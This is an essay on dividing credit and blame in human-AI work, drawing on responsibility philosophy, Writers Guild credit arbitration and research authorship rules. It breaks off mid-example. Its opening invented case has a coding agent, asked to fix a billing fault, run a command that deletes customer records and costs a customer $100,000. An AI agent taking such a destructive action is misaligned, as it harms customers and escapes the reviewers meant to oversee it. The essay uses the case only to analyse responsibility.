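# Allocating credit and blame for the work of human and AI teams

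## Why is it hard to say who answers for the work of people and AI agents?

People now hand whole tasks to AI agents. In these arrangements, called agentic workflows, the agent plans and carries out several steps, while people set the goal, grant permissions or approve particular actions. Somebody then has to decide who gets the credit for a good result, meaning the recognition and any rewards, or who was at fault for a bad one, who has to explain it and who pays. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about who is responsible for bad outcomes, usually in cases involving government departments, ships or robots, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI agents.

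### An invented case

Suppose a company runs a billing service for other businesses, and one of its engineers asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands, to fix a billing fault. The agent issues a command that deletes customer records, and a customer loses $100,000 as a result. The company's software allows such a command if either a manager has given the agent standing permission or a reviewer has approved the command. In this case both had happened, and the reviewer had 200 approvals to get through that day.

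The developer in this story is the organisation that built the AI model inside the agent. The billing company is the deployer because it put the system into service, and the manager who set the agent's permissions acted on the company's behalf. The engineer who gave the agent its task is the user. The reviewer is a supervisor, meaning a person who monitors an agent or approves its actions.

We can establish how events led to a loss, and who caused it, without deciding whether anyone is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a laboratory scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her eye and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her for them.

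Blame is the judgment that a party is at fault for a bad result. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires a faulty act as well as a causal link. Whether the reviewer's approval was a faulty act depends on what a careful person can check in two minutes and twenty-four seconds, the average time for each of 200 approvals in an unbroken eight-hour day. It also depends on who thought 200 was a reasonable number.

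Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, accept judgment and put things right, and a party can have that duty without being at fault. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose work Cooper and colleagues build on, describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions, and the actor has to respond. The billing company's chief executive may never have heard of the command and still have to explain it to the customer.

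Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The company might owe the customer money under its contract even though no employee did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that writers often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing. But in the billing case, the company could settle its liability by paying $100,000 without anyone learning why the agent deleted the records or whether it is about to do so again.

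### Many hands

The oldest of these difficulties is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe responsibility for the result to any of them. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that blaming only the organisation makes its members equally blameworthy or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

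Thompson would rather keep asking whether individuals are responsible, using two ordinary criteria. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal criterion has a problem in the billing case. The standard test is whether the harm would have happened but for the person's act. Without the manager's standing permission, the command would still have run, because the reviewer approved it. Without the approval, it would still have run, because of the permission. By this test neither of them caused the deletion, although between them they let the command through. Thompson discusses the same problem in a common workplace excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then no one is responsible. The legal philosophers H. L.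 A. Hart and Tony Honoré solve this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that test, the manager and the reviewer both caused the deletion.

That makes them open to blame but doesn't settle how much they deserve. Thompson uses the other criterion to judge this. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and someone in charge can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. So the fact that nobody could have predicted this exact command does not excuse the manager. The reviewer's excuse is closer to compulsion, that they had to either approve quickly or let the queue pile up. Thompson argues that having few options does not remove responsibility, but that whoever assigns the blame must specify which options were realistic. Doing so here shifts blame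 away from the reviewer and towards whoever decided how long the queue should be.

Even then, the damage can exceed the sum of what all the individuals did wrong, as Thompson argues it does in large organisational failures. The billing case is a smaller example, in which an over-generous permission and a hurried glance cost $100,000.

Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem into computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the analysis as many hands at four levels:

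- Inside a software company, no single person is responsible for all the development decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and the finished system often leans on code from elsewhere.
- Software systems depend on other software systems, which may themselves be unreliable.
- Hardware contributes too, and it can be hard to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine.

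Machine learning makes the pattern recursive, because a company that builds on somebody else's trained model is using a component that many people already helped to make. The billing company could perhaps reconstruct what its own staff did, but it has much less chance of finding out which choice during the model's training made the agent likely to resort to a deletion. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

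The same problem arises well outside software. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical bank where an AI model and an employee, working together on loans, have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer followed the workflow, the vendor insists that the model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit cannot identify a single decisive act. Even a complete log might not let the unit do so, partly because the person's and the model's contributions are hard to separate. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls an AI-shaped decision that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind an "unowned judgment". One example is a reviewer's approval of a command that the reviewer cannot explain.

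### The responsibility gap

The worry about many hands is that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell which of them is to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises the more radical worry that with some machines, no one is to blame.

Matthias starts from the widely accepted view that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for harm the machine causes while behaving as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. No manual can fully set out what a learning machine will do, because its behaviour depends partly on experience it gains after leaving the factory. In Matthias's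 example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone in the building could have predicted it. Society can then either give up such machines, which Matthias did not think realistic, or live with harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

Putting a person in charge of checking the machine does not always solve the problem. Matthias points out that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast to follow. In the case of automated diagnosis, Matthias adds, anyone who could supply every machine with a human expert would not need the machine. The reviewer was formally in control of the agent but had only a couple of minutes to check each command. The reviewer is therefore in danger of becoming what the anthropologist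 Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

Still, the billing case does not look like a true gap, because the manager seems to be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible even if they lack control at the moment things go wrong. One example is a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but we still hold them responsible because they knew of the risk, were able to weigh it and chose to take it. On this view, someone can be responsible for an autonomous system's mistake without being able to predict that exact mistake, as long as the kind of mistake was foreseeable. Deleting data is surely a foreseeable kind of mistake for an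 agent that has the power to delete data. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences really were unforeseeable, so it claims only that autonomous systems do not necessarily create gaps.

It is less clear who corresponds to the epileptic driver. According to the chapter, the most obvious culprit is the user, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. In the billing case, the user is an engineer who asked for a repair and may have had no say over what the agent was allowed to run. In the driver's case, one person knew the risk, weighed it and took it. In the billing case, the manager who granted the permission, whoever staffed the review queue and the developer who released the model each took part of the risk. The argument therefore closes the gap but leaves us with the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* reaches a similar result by a different route: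 either the supposed gap reduces to many hands, or we have to accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology produces responsibility gaps, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some are welcome. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think researchers often talk past one another because they leave their metaphysical assumptions unstated, and this seems right. Much of the dispute depends on whether "responsible" means deserving punishment or owing an answer.

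### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes responsibility to mean owing an answer, and finds the opposite of a responsibility gap. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The model is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck rather than carelessness. The driver is not to blame, but would do the family a further wrong by shrugging and walking off, because they are entitled to ask what happened and the driver owes them a reply.

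Nearly everyone who builds, tests, deploys or operates an AI system has some obligation to guard against the harms it might do, and many of them contribute when it does harm, so there is an abundance of responsibility. Kiener gives an example very similar to the billing case, in which an engineer's software and an operator's settings are each sufficient to crash a vehicle. Both people are fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible. Kiener takes this distinction from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. The manager and the reviewer are therefore each fully answerable to the customer, even though the other also approved the command.

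On Kiener's account, which of the two people must answer to the customer can depend, surprisingly, on a programming detail that neither had heard of. Suppose the software checks for standing permission first and, having found it, never checks for the reviewer's approval. The approval is then an unused backup, so on this account the reviewer did not cause the deletion and need not answer for it, though perhaps for approving carelessly.

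Kiener says that an abundance of answerable people also creates a dilemma, because there are too many to pursue them all and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that those with more responsibility might have to answer first, but how much responsibility each person has depends on one's theory of causation, and the same people rank differently under rival theories. This is persuasive as an account of accountability, and it explains why hearing "the system did it" is so irritating. But it leaves blame open until somebody has investigated, and it was never meant to settle who pays the $100,000.

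### Why the agent does not answer for itself

It is hard to blame the agent, even though it chose the command. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison of a computer to a bullet, which plays an active part in a shooting but intends nothing. They also warn against blaming the computer because people who have found one explanation tend to stop looking for the humans responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that blame is pointless unless it can affect its target. It argues that blame cannot affect present machines, but doesn't rule out that it could affect future ones.

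In law, compensation has to come from someone who has assets and whom the injured party can sue, and an AI system has no such legal standing. According to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 stops companies from arguing that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would prevent AI systems from owning property, including intellectual property, and would make the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for harm it causes. The developer could also be liable for defects. An Ohio bill quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood.

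AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, by contrast, argues that when an advanced agent acts on its own, it may be difficult to prove that any particular human or company was negligent, so refusing the agent legal standing could leave nobody liable. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap argument, and it is only as strong as the case that the gap exists. Legal standing for the agent would also do little for the customer unless someone gave the agent money to pay compensation.

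Credit, like blame, needs a recipient, because pay, reputation and ownership have to go to somebody. In many institutions, a person who accepts credit also accepts a duty to answer for the work, which an AI system cannot do. Research journals that refuse to list AI systems as authors do so largely for this reason. But even when the agent isn't listed, whoever divides the credit still has to decide where the credit for its part of the work goes.

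The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill under which developers, distributors and deployers could share liability according to what each actually contributed. Somebody would then have to determine those contributions, as some institutions already do when assigning credit. When screenwriters disagree about who wrote a film, a panel of their peers reads the drafts and decides whose names appear on it. Many scientific journals print a statement of what each person did for a paper. Could methods like these also divide the blame when an agent deletes a customer's records?

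## How does a writers' guild decide who gets credit?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents American film and television writers and has controlled writing credits since the 1940s. Its panels settle disputed film credits through a procedure it calls credit arbitration. The guild is formally two unions, WGA West and WGA East, which share one contract with the studios and one set of credit rules.

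### What a credit is worth

Screenwriters give up the copyright in their work as a condition of employment, so the studio is legally the author. In *Screen Credit and the Writers Guild of America, 1938-2000*, the legal scholar Catherine Fisk used the guild's archives to show how credit makes up for part of that loss. Credited writers receive residuals, payments for later use of a film, and they may keep certain rights in the story. Credit also helps them get their next job.

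Before the guild won control, the studios handed out credits as they liked. The screenwriters John August and Craig Mazin point out in their podcast episode *How writing credits work* (2015) that companies still do this on animated features the guild's contract does not cover. A studio that has promised a writer a bonus for getting credit can save money by withholding it. A director on good terms with the studio can simply ask for one.

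Fisk describes the system that replaced this as law without the state. The guild's members vote on the rules, the contract requires the studios to follow the results, and the courts play almost no part.

### From the studio's proposal to a final credit

Writers have to create the evidence for their credit long before there is a dispute. According to the WGA's *Credits Survival Guide*, the cover page of every draft must name the first writer, everyone who has revised the script since, and whoever made the current revisions, with the date. Writers must leave earlier names on the page even if they think none of the earlier writing survives. Arbiters may read only written material that reached the company, not scenes that somebody described in conversation, so writers should also keep copies and proof of delivery.

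When filming ends, the company sends the guild and every participating writer a Notice of Tentative Writing Credits and the final shooting script. A participating writer is, roughly, anyone the company employed to work on the story or screenplay, or a professional writer who sold the company material. Under WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*, a writer who accepts the proposed credits doesn't need to respond, but one who objects must protest in writing by the deadline in the notice. The deadline must allow at least 12 business days, or seven if the company declares an emergency.

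The writers can also decide the credits themselves if they all agree before arbitration and the contract permits the form of credit they choose. The company may not suggest a form to them. Even if nobody objects, a proposal goes to arbitration when the company proposes a writing credit for a director or producer who worked alongside other writers, credit for three writers on one screenplay, or one of the rarer "screen story" or "adaptation" credits.

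The guild next settles disputes about the evidence. Writers may disagree about when a draft was finished, whose changes it contains, whether it ever reached the company, or whether a document is part of the script or only a producer's notes. A special committee of three guild members hears testimony, looks at the documents and makes a ruling that binds the arbiters. If the committee decides that one draft came before another, the arbiters must weigh the contributions in that order, and the writers may not argue otherwise in their statements.

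The guild mostly declines to investigate whether a later writer had seen an earlier draft. If the two drafts are significantly similar, the arbiters must presume that the later writer had access to the earlier one, and no evidence can rebut this. When two people were writing at the same time, the guild decides case by case whether to apply the presumption. The presumption must sometimes be unfair to a writer who invented the same scene independently, but it spares the arbiters a question they could rarely answer.

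The arbiters come from a list of guild members who have either belonged for at least five years or earned three screen credits. Each writer may strike a reasonable number of names from the list without giving a reason. The guild's staff then choose three arbiters from the remaining names. At least two of the three must have served on two or more earlier panels.

The arbiters know the writers only as Writer A, Writer B and so on, in the order they worked. The writers and the company never learn who the arbiters are, and the arbiters don't learn each other's names. The WGA explains that this protects arbiters from retaliation and outside pressure, which matters because an arbiter's next employer might be the producer whose claim they have just rejected.

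Each writer may send the arbiters a statement, normally one to five pages long, within 72 hours of hearing that the material is complete. The statement may not mention money that depends on the credit, include letters of support, or point out that the studio approved the film after a particular draft. It can direct the arbiters to passages in the scripts, but it isn't evidence. The arbiters must decide on the written material alone. They consider how much of each writer's work survives in the final shooting script and must ignore which draft they thought was best.

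Each of the three arbiters reads everything alone and reports a decision by phone. If they disagree, they hold a conference call, still anonymously, and try to reach a unanimous decision. If that fails, the majority decides. Each arbiter also writes a summary of their reasons, which a writer considering an appeal can ask to see.

A writer has 24 hours from hearing the result to request an appeal. WGA East allows only four grounds:

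- An arbiter neglected their duty.
- Somebody put undue influence on an arbiter.
- Someone misread, misapplied or broke guild policy.
- Important written material has turned up that was, for a valid reason, unavailable before.

The appeal goes to a Policy Review Board, made up of three members of the guild's credits committee. They aren't allowed to read the scripts to judge the contributions. They can uphold the decision, send it back to the same arbiters or order a new panel, but they can't award a credit.

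The whole process, including any appeal, must finish within 21 business days of the request for arbitration, or ten in an emergency. The guild's contract with the studios (WGA, 2023) lets it ask for more time if, for example, there is a lot of material, and a company may not unreasonably refuse. But if the guild misses the final deadline, the company may make its own proposed credits final, which explains much of the hurry in the earlier steps.

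### How much of a script earns a credit

The share of the final script that a writer must have contributed to get credit depends on whether the screenplay is "original". The guild defines a screenplay as original if the company did not assign the writer any source material, such as a novel, and the first writer on the project wrote the screenplay with no other writer's material coming in between. Sequels and remakes are always non-original. The guild defines a "production executive" as anyone with a producing or directing credit on the film.

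| Writer | Original screenplay | Non-original screenplay |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | More than 33% | More than 33% |
| Later writer | 50% | More than 33% |
| Later writer who is a production executive | More than 50% | More than 33% |

The first writer of an original screenplay also gets at least a share of the "Story by" credit, however much other people rewrite the script. Normally no more than two writers can share a screenplay credit, though arbiters may allow three in unusual cases. A team counts as one writer. Film credits join teammates with an ampersand and separate writers with "and", so "Screenplay by Rick Jaffa & Amanda Silver and Colin Trevorrow & Derek Connolly", the credit on *Jurassic World*, names two teams that worked separately.

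Arbiters apply the percentages by judgment. The 33% figure, for example, describes how large a contribution has to seem to an experienced reader. WGA East tells arbiters that they "obviously" cannot work out a contribution by counting lines or pages. They have to consider dramatic construction, original and different scenes, characters and their relationships, and dialogue, and decide which of these matter most in the particular script. One new line revealing that the detective is the victim's daughter could change the meaning of every scene before it, while cutting 200 lines of banter could leave the film much the same. For the same reason, the guild advises writers against filling their statements with grids and calculations.

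Suppose a writer sells an original thriller and the company hires a second writer to improve it. The second writer keeps the plot but replaces several scenes, gives the heroine a brother and rewrites much of the dialogue. Two arbiters judge that the second writer contributed 45% of the final script, and the third judges 50%. The vote is therefore two to one against giving the second writer screenplay credit. The first writer gets the residuals and the sole "Written by" credit, which covers both story and screenplay.

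If the first script had adapted a novel, the same 45% would have earned the second writer a share of the screenplay credit. If the second writer had also directed the original thriller, even the third arbiter would have had to vote no, because a director counts as a production executive, and a production executive who is a later writer needs more than 50%.

So sole credit goes to a writer who, in the majority's view, wrote 55% of the script. The guild accepts results like this partly to protect whoever started with a blank page, and partly because it believes credits are worth more when there are fewer of them.

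### Directors, producers and people who want their names off

Directors and producers have to prove more than other writers to get a writing credit, because they are well placed to abuse the system. They may have hired the other writers, and they can often put their own pages into the script. They must show that they worked on the script as a writer and did a full share of the writing. According to WGA East, their contribution must consist of all four elements of a screenplay, whereas other writers can qualify on any of them. Giving a writer instructions or suggestions, even in writing, generally doesn't count as writing.

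When joint work begins, a director who intends to claim credit as part of a team must tell the guild and the other writer in writing. Otherwise the guild attributes all of the joint material to the other writer. This rule seems sensible because it makes people declare who is doing the work before anyone knows whether the credit will be valuable.

Producers and directors once had to contribute more than 50% of the screenplay to get credit on adaptations as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members approve new rules on credits* (2010) reported that 87% of voting members chose to apply the ordinary one-third requirement instead. TheWrap's *WGA Members Vote to Change Screenplay Credit Rules* reported that members cast more than 1,400 ballots. They kept the higher requirement for original scripts, where a powerful newcomer would be taking credit from the person who began the project.

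A writer who doesn't want a credit may give it up only if other writers also took part in the film. The writer must withdraw before the case goes to arbitration and must have a "personal cause", such as a violation of their principles or the mutilation of their work. If the other writers object, arbiters decide whether the cause is genuine. Nobody can withdraw after an arbitration has settled the credits.

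A writer who withdraws also loses every right that comes with the credit, including residuals. A writer who uses a pseudonym keeps those rights, but the contract guarantees a pseudonym only to writers who are paid less than $200,000 for the film and ask within five business days of the final decision. So a writer who takes the money for a script generally has to accept being associated with the film.

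### Who gets credit for an AI's draft?

In their 2023 contract, the WGA and the studios agreed that because AI is not a person, it cannot be a "writer", and the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers write. When the guild decides credits, it also doesn't count AI text that nobody has previously published or exploited as source material.

In the contract's example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The company has to pay Writer A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an extra sum due to writers who start with no assigned material. If it later hires Writer B to revise the result, it can pay B the rewrite rate, and the arbiters consider A's version when they judge B's claim. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* tells members that anyone in Writer A's position "would be treated as the first writer". A studio therefore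 can't save money by generating a poor draft and paying a person a lower fee to fix it.

This also seems to affect how much each writer must contribute to get credit. If there is no other source material, Writer A's screenplay fits the guild's definition of an original one, just as if A had started with a blank page. Writer A would then need to contribute only a little over 33% of the final script, while Writer B would need to contribute 50%.

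When an earlier human writer doesn't want credit, the arbiters still read that writer's drafts so that they can separate the earlier work from what came later. They can't separate out an AI's work this way, because they read only literary and source material and the AI's draft is neither. Writer A could therefore get the credit, and also the blame, for scenes that the AI wrote.

Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the resulting script counts as literary material like any other script. A company may not require a writer to use a program that generates script text, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. This includes AI-generated notes on a script, according to the WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*.

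The agreement that the WGA (2026) reached with the studios keeps these rules until 1 May 2030 and does not change how arbiters divide credit. Its one addition on AI requires a company that is paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system to notify the guild in writing.

These rules are a clear and easily applied way to protect writers' pay, but they deliberately produce an inaccurate record of who or what wrote the words.

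### What writers dislike about it

Colin Trevorrow, who directed *Jurassic World* and shared its screenplay credit, complained after the film's arbitration of "the ugliness that it often breeds". The first decision included no story credit. Mazin, who then co-chaired the guild's screen credits committee, discussed the case with August at the time and thought that the rules almost required one. The final credits, issued after a second review, included a story credit. So the guild can correct a mistake about its own rules, but a writer cannot appeal just because they think the arbiters misjudged the scripts.

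The secrecy makes this harder to accept. Writers never see each other's statements, so they can't reply to a misleading one. The guild also asks them not to comment publicly on the arbiters' written decisions or on the hearings before and after arbitration. One group of members complained that a writer who loses has to "silently play along with a charade".

The guild has a good defence for keeping arbiters anonymous, and its staff check every statement against the rules. It is less clear why the statements must be kept secret from the other writers. The secrecy probably does limited harm, since arbiters always give the drafts more weight than the statements.

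Mazin said in 2015 that the guild had never lost a lawsuit over credits. But writers who work under the contract waive their claims against the guild over its credit decisions, and the contract makes those decisions final. The court record is therefore poor evidence that arbiters judge authorship correctly, though it is good evidence that the procedure holds up legally. A second panel reads the same scripts only if something went wrong with the first panel's procedure or evidence, so the guild does not routinely learn how often two panels would agree.

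The most common complaint is that the result is all or nothing. According to the WGA's *Screen Credits Referendum 2021* (2021), the guild determined credits for 213 films in 2020, and 185 participating writers on 69 of those films received no credit. The WGA committee that studied the problem noted in a letter that a crew member who works on a film for a single day gets a credit, while a writer who works on it for months may not.

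In *IEG Members Statement in Support of the ADDITIONAL LITERARY MATERIAL Credit*, members of WGA West's Inclusion and Equity Group called it unconscionable that someone could write up to 49% of a script and receive no screen credit. They argued that this most hurts women, writers of colour and others whom studios often hire late, to polish dialogue or work on particular characters. The guild published their statement alongside others for and against reform. In one, screenwriter Dante Harper described working continuously for ten years, on more than 15 films, before getting a first screen credit.

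The committee's remedy was a new end credit, "Additional Literary Material", for every participating writer who gets no other writing credit. It shows that the person worked on the film, but not that they were an author of it. Mazin, one of the opponents, called it "a record of employment and not of authorship" and said that 20 such credits would only show that a writer had failed 20 times. In *Why I changed my mind on end credits*, his podcast partner August (2021), who had helped to draft the credit, urged members to vote for it.

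WGA East's *Members Vote Yes on Screen Credits Rule Change* (2021) announced that the proposal passed with 73% of the vote. The credit has been available since January 2022 and brings no residuals. WGA East's *Additional Literary Material Credit* explains that writers can decline it or use a pseudonym, and that each studio chooses whether to show it on screen. A studio that shows it must list every eligible writer who hasn't declined it. Online databases can list the names whether or not the studio shows them.

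This partly answers the complaint, because the second writer of the thriller would now have public proof of having worked on it. But the names appear in alphabetical order, so nobody can tell from the list whether a writer wrote 45% of the film or had their entire draft discarded.

Some members also worry that credits encourage unnecessary rewriting. A later writer who thinks the existing dialogue is fine gets no credit for leaving it alone. Craig Stiles and six other members wrote, in the same collection of statements, that agents already push producers into rewrites that scripts don't need. They feared that a credit with no minimum contribution would make this worse, and that directors would start demanding a writing contract before agreeing to join a film.

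The guild answered that directors could not simply give the new credit to themselves or their friends, because only people who had submitted written material under a guild contract would qualify. That addresses favouritism, but a director who gets a contract and writes a few pages still qualifies. For the main credits, the guild relies on the 50% requirement, so a light rewrite of an original script is not enough to earn one. A later writer who wants the credit still has a reason to rewrite half of the script.

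## How do research papers record who did what and who answers for it?

Scientific papers list their authors under the title, in a byline. Being listed helps researchers get jobs, promotions and prizes, and also makes them answerable for what the paper claims. Journals expect authorship to settle both credit and responsibility, whereas the Writers Guild's arbiters only have to decide who gets credit.

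The byline isn't a very good guide to who did what or who answers for the work. Readers often can't tell from it who did what, because some disciplines list authors alphabetically while others order them by seniority or contribution. In 2015, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass under 5,154 names. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote explains in *What's the Point of Authors?* that the names came from the membership of two large projects. Many of these people had not read the paper, and some had died by the time it appeared.

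Other bylines are deliberately misleading. Ghost authors write papers without being named on them, often to hide a company's interest. Habgood-Coote cites research that found as many as a fifth of papers in medical journals had ghost authors. Gift authors are named on papers they did not contribute to. In a 2005 survey of scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, 10% admitted to assigning authorship inappropriately.

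### Contributors and guarantors

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals stop listing authors and instead list contributors, who had done the work, and guarantors, who took responsibility for the integrity of the whole paper. A technician who ran 500 blood tests could get credit for them without having to defend the paper's conclusions. If the technician had invented the results, both the technician and the guarantor would have to answer for it.

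Biomedical journals adopted this only in part. They added a contributor statement and a guarantor at the end of the paper but kept the byline, so they still needed a rule for who counts as an author.

The best-known rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

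- They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
- They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the version to be published.
- They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that any question about its accuracy or integrity is properly investigated and resolved.

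People who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or polished the language belong in the acknowledgements.

The fourth criterion ties credit to accountability, even for parts of the work the author had nothing to do with. Suppose a statistician and a surgeon publish a trial together, and a reader notices that the surgeon's patient records are inconsistent. The statistician isn't to blame for the records but can't ignore the problem. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author was responsible for which part and to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work.

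Habgood-Coote points out that holding every author accountable for every claim gives them all a reason to check the whole paper, which should make papers better but takes a lot of work. This is unworkable for a paper with 5,154 authors. The ICMJE criteria can also leave a paper with no authors, if some people did the research, others wrote it up and nobody met every criterion. ICMJE reduces this risk by requiring that anyone who meets the first criterion gets the chance to meet the others.

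The word "substantial" is also a problem because ICMJE gives no figure for it. The Writers Guild gives its arbiters a figure, such as 33%, though they can only apply it by judgment. Habgood-Coote suspects that senior researchers adjust the meaning of words like "substantial" to get the byline they want.

ICMJE says that journal editors should not arbitrate authorship disputes and that the institution where the research took place should investigate instead. A junior researcher in dispute with the head of a laboratory therefore has to rely on an employer that may be more eager to keep the laboratory head. A screenwriter, by contrast, can submit the drafts to three anonymous peers and get a decision within weeks.

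### Fourteen kinds of contribution

Contributor statements can be in ordinary prose, but many journals use the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, which divides research into 14 roles. A contributor can hold several roles and can share any of them with others.

| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals |
| Data curation | Cleaning, annotating and maintaining data |
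| Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining money for the project |
| Investigation | Doing experiments or collecting evidence |
| Methodology | Designing methods and creating models |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the research |
| Resources | Providing materials, samples, instruments or computing |
| Software | Writing and testing code |
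| Supervision | Overseeing the research and mentoring |
| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced |
| Visualization | Presenting the data and results visually |
| Writing: original draft | Preparing the first draft |
| Writing: review and editing | Commenting on and revising the text |

*Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) cites a count by Allen and colleagues, who found CRediT roles in about 850,000 papers, or 22.5% of the 2024 publications with available full text in one prominent database.

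Solen and colleagues also describe their own contributions in prose, which makes it possible to see what a CRediT version would lose. Translated into CRediT roles, their account might read:

> Solen: conceptualization, formal analysis, writing. Willett: software, writing. McNutt: conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, software, writing.

With the CRediT version, a reader who doubts the analysis knows to ask Solen or McNutt and can see that Willett had no part in it. But the prose version explains that Willett joined late, and the paper adds that he had been one of the study's participants before becoming an author. That might matter to a reader judging how independent the conclusions are, and CRediT has no place to record it.

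The "software" entry is also incomplete. McNutt and Willett each built a prototype tool for writing contributor statements, and the paper discloses that both made significant use of AI coding. Anyone who read only the roles would assume that they wrote the code themselves.

None of the 14 roles covers answering for the paper. Someone listed under "validation" has checked whether the results can be reproduced, but hasn't promised to deal with problems that come up later.

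Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers to describe who did what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then in CRediT terms. The list reminded some of them of work they would have forgotten. Others found it too detailed, or not detailed enough. It had no obvious role for recruiting participants or getting ethical approval. The participants were mostly people McNutt had worked with and their contacts, so the survey can't show how common these opinions are.

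The researchers decided not to release the responses, partly because co-authors might disagree about who had done what, and reading each other's answers could start a conflict. This risk is also a reason for some caution about published contribution statements. Co-authors have to agree on the wording, some of them depend on others for their next job, and nobody outside the group checks the statement against the work.

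### Splitting the author into four

Habgood-Coote thinks that better definitions of authorship won't help, because people want authorship to do conflicting things. They want it to give credit for the work, create a speaker who stands behind the claims, help readers judge how far to trust those claims, provide someone to praise or censure, and help researchers get jobs and prizes.

A researcher who spent years collecting data may think a colleague's paper draws a false conclusion from it. She deserves credit for the data, but putting her name on the paper would commit her to a claim she doesn't believe. A Nobel laureate who helps a student faces a different problem. People may not read the paper unless the laureate's name is on it, but then they will give the laureate the credit.

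Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a vast set of mathematical tables in France and hired unemployed hairdressers to do the arithmetic. By his account, they knew little more than addition and subtraction. They deserved credit for producing the numbers, but only Prony and the mathematicians who assisted him could have defended the tables against a critic.

Habgood-Coote would therefore replace the author with four roles:

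- A contributor put labour of any kind into the project.
- A writer helped to write the paper, and is responsible for its being sincere and consistent and for its claims being known to be true.
- A spokesperson coordinates replies to criticism and decides whether to retract the paper.
- A guarantor gives their word that all the claims are true.

The hairdressers would be contributors and Prony would be the guarantor. The doubting researcher could be a contributor without taking any other role. Habgood-Coote's own paper lists 41 contributors, most of whom would normally have appeared in the acknowledgements, and names only Habgood-Coote in the other three roles.

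This proposal is a clear improvement on the byline, but it relies heavily on the guarantor's promise. Habgood-Coote would let a team bring in a senior researcher as guarantor who had contributed nothing to the research. That person's assurance is useful only if they have had the time and expertise to check the paper. In very large collaborations, nobody may be able to do this, and Habgood-Coote accepts that such papers might have to go without a guarantor or make the whole group answerable. In his shorter summary of the proposal, the guarantor vouches for the headline claim, which is a much easier promise to keep.

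### When a paper turns out to be wrong

Suppose a trial reports that doubling the dose of a drug is safe. A year later, somebody notices that a junior researcher swapped two columns while cleaning the data. The statistician analysed the swapped data correctly, and the head of the laboratory wrote the paper.

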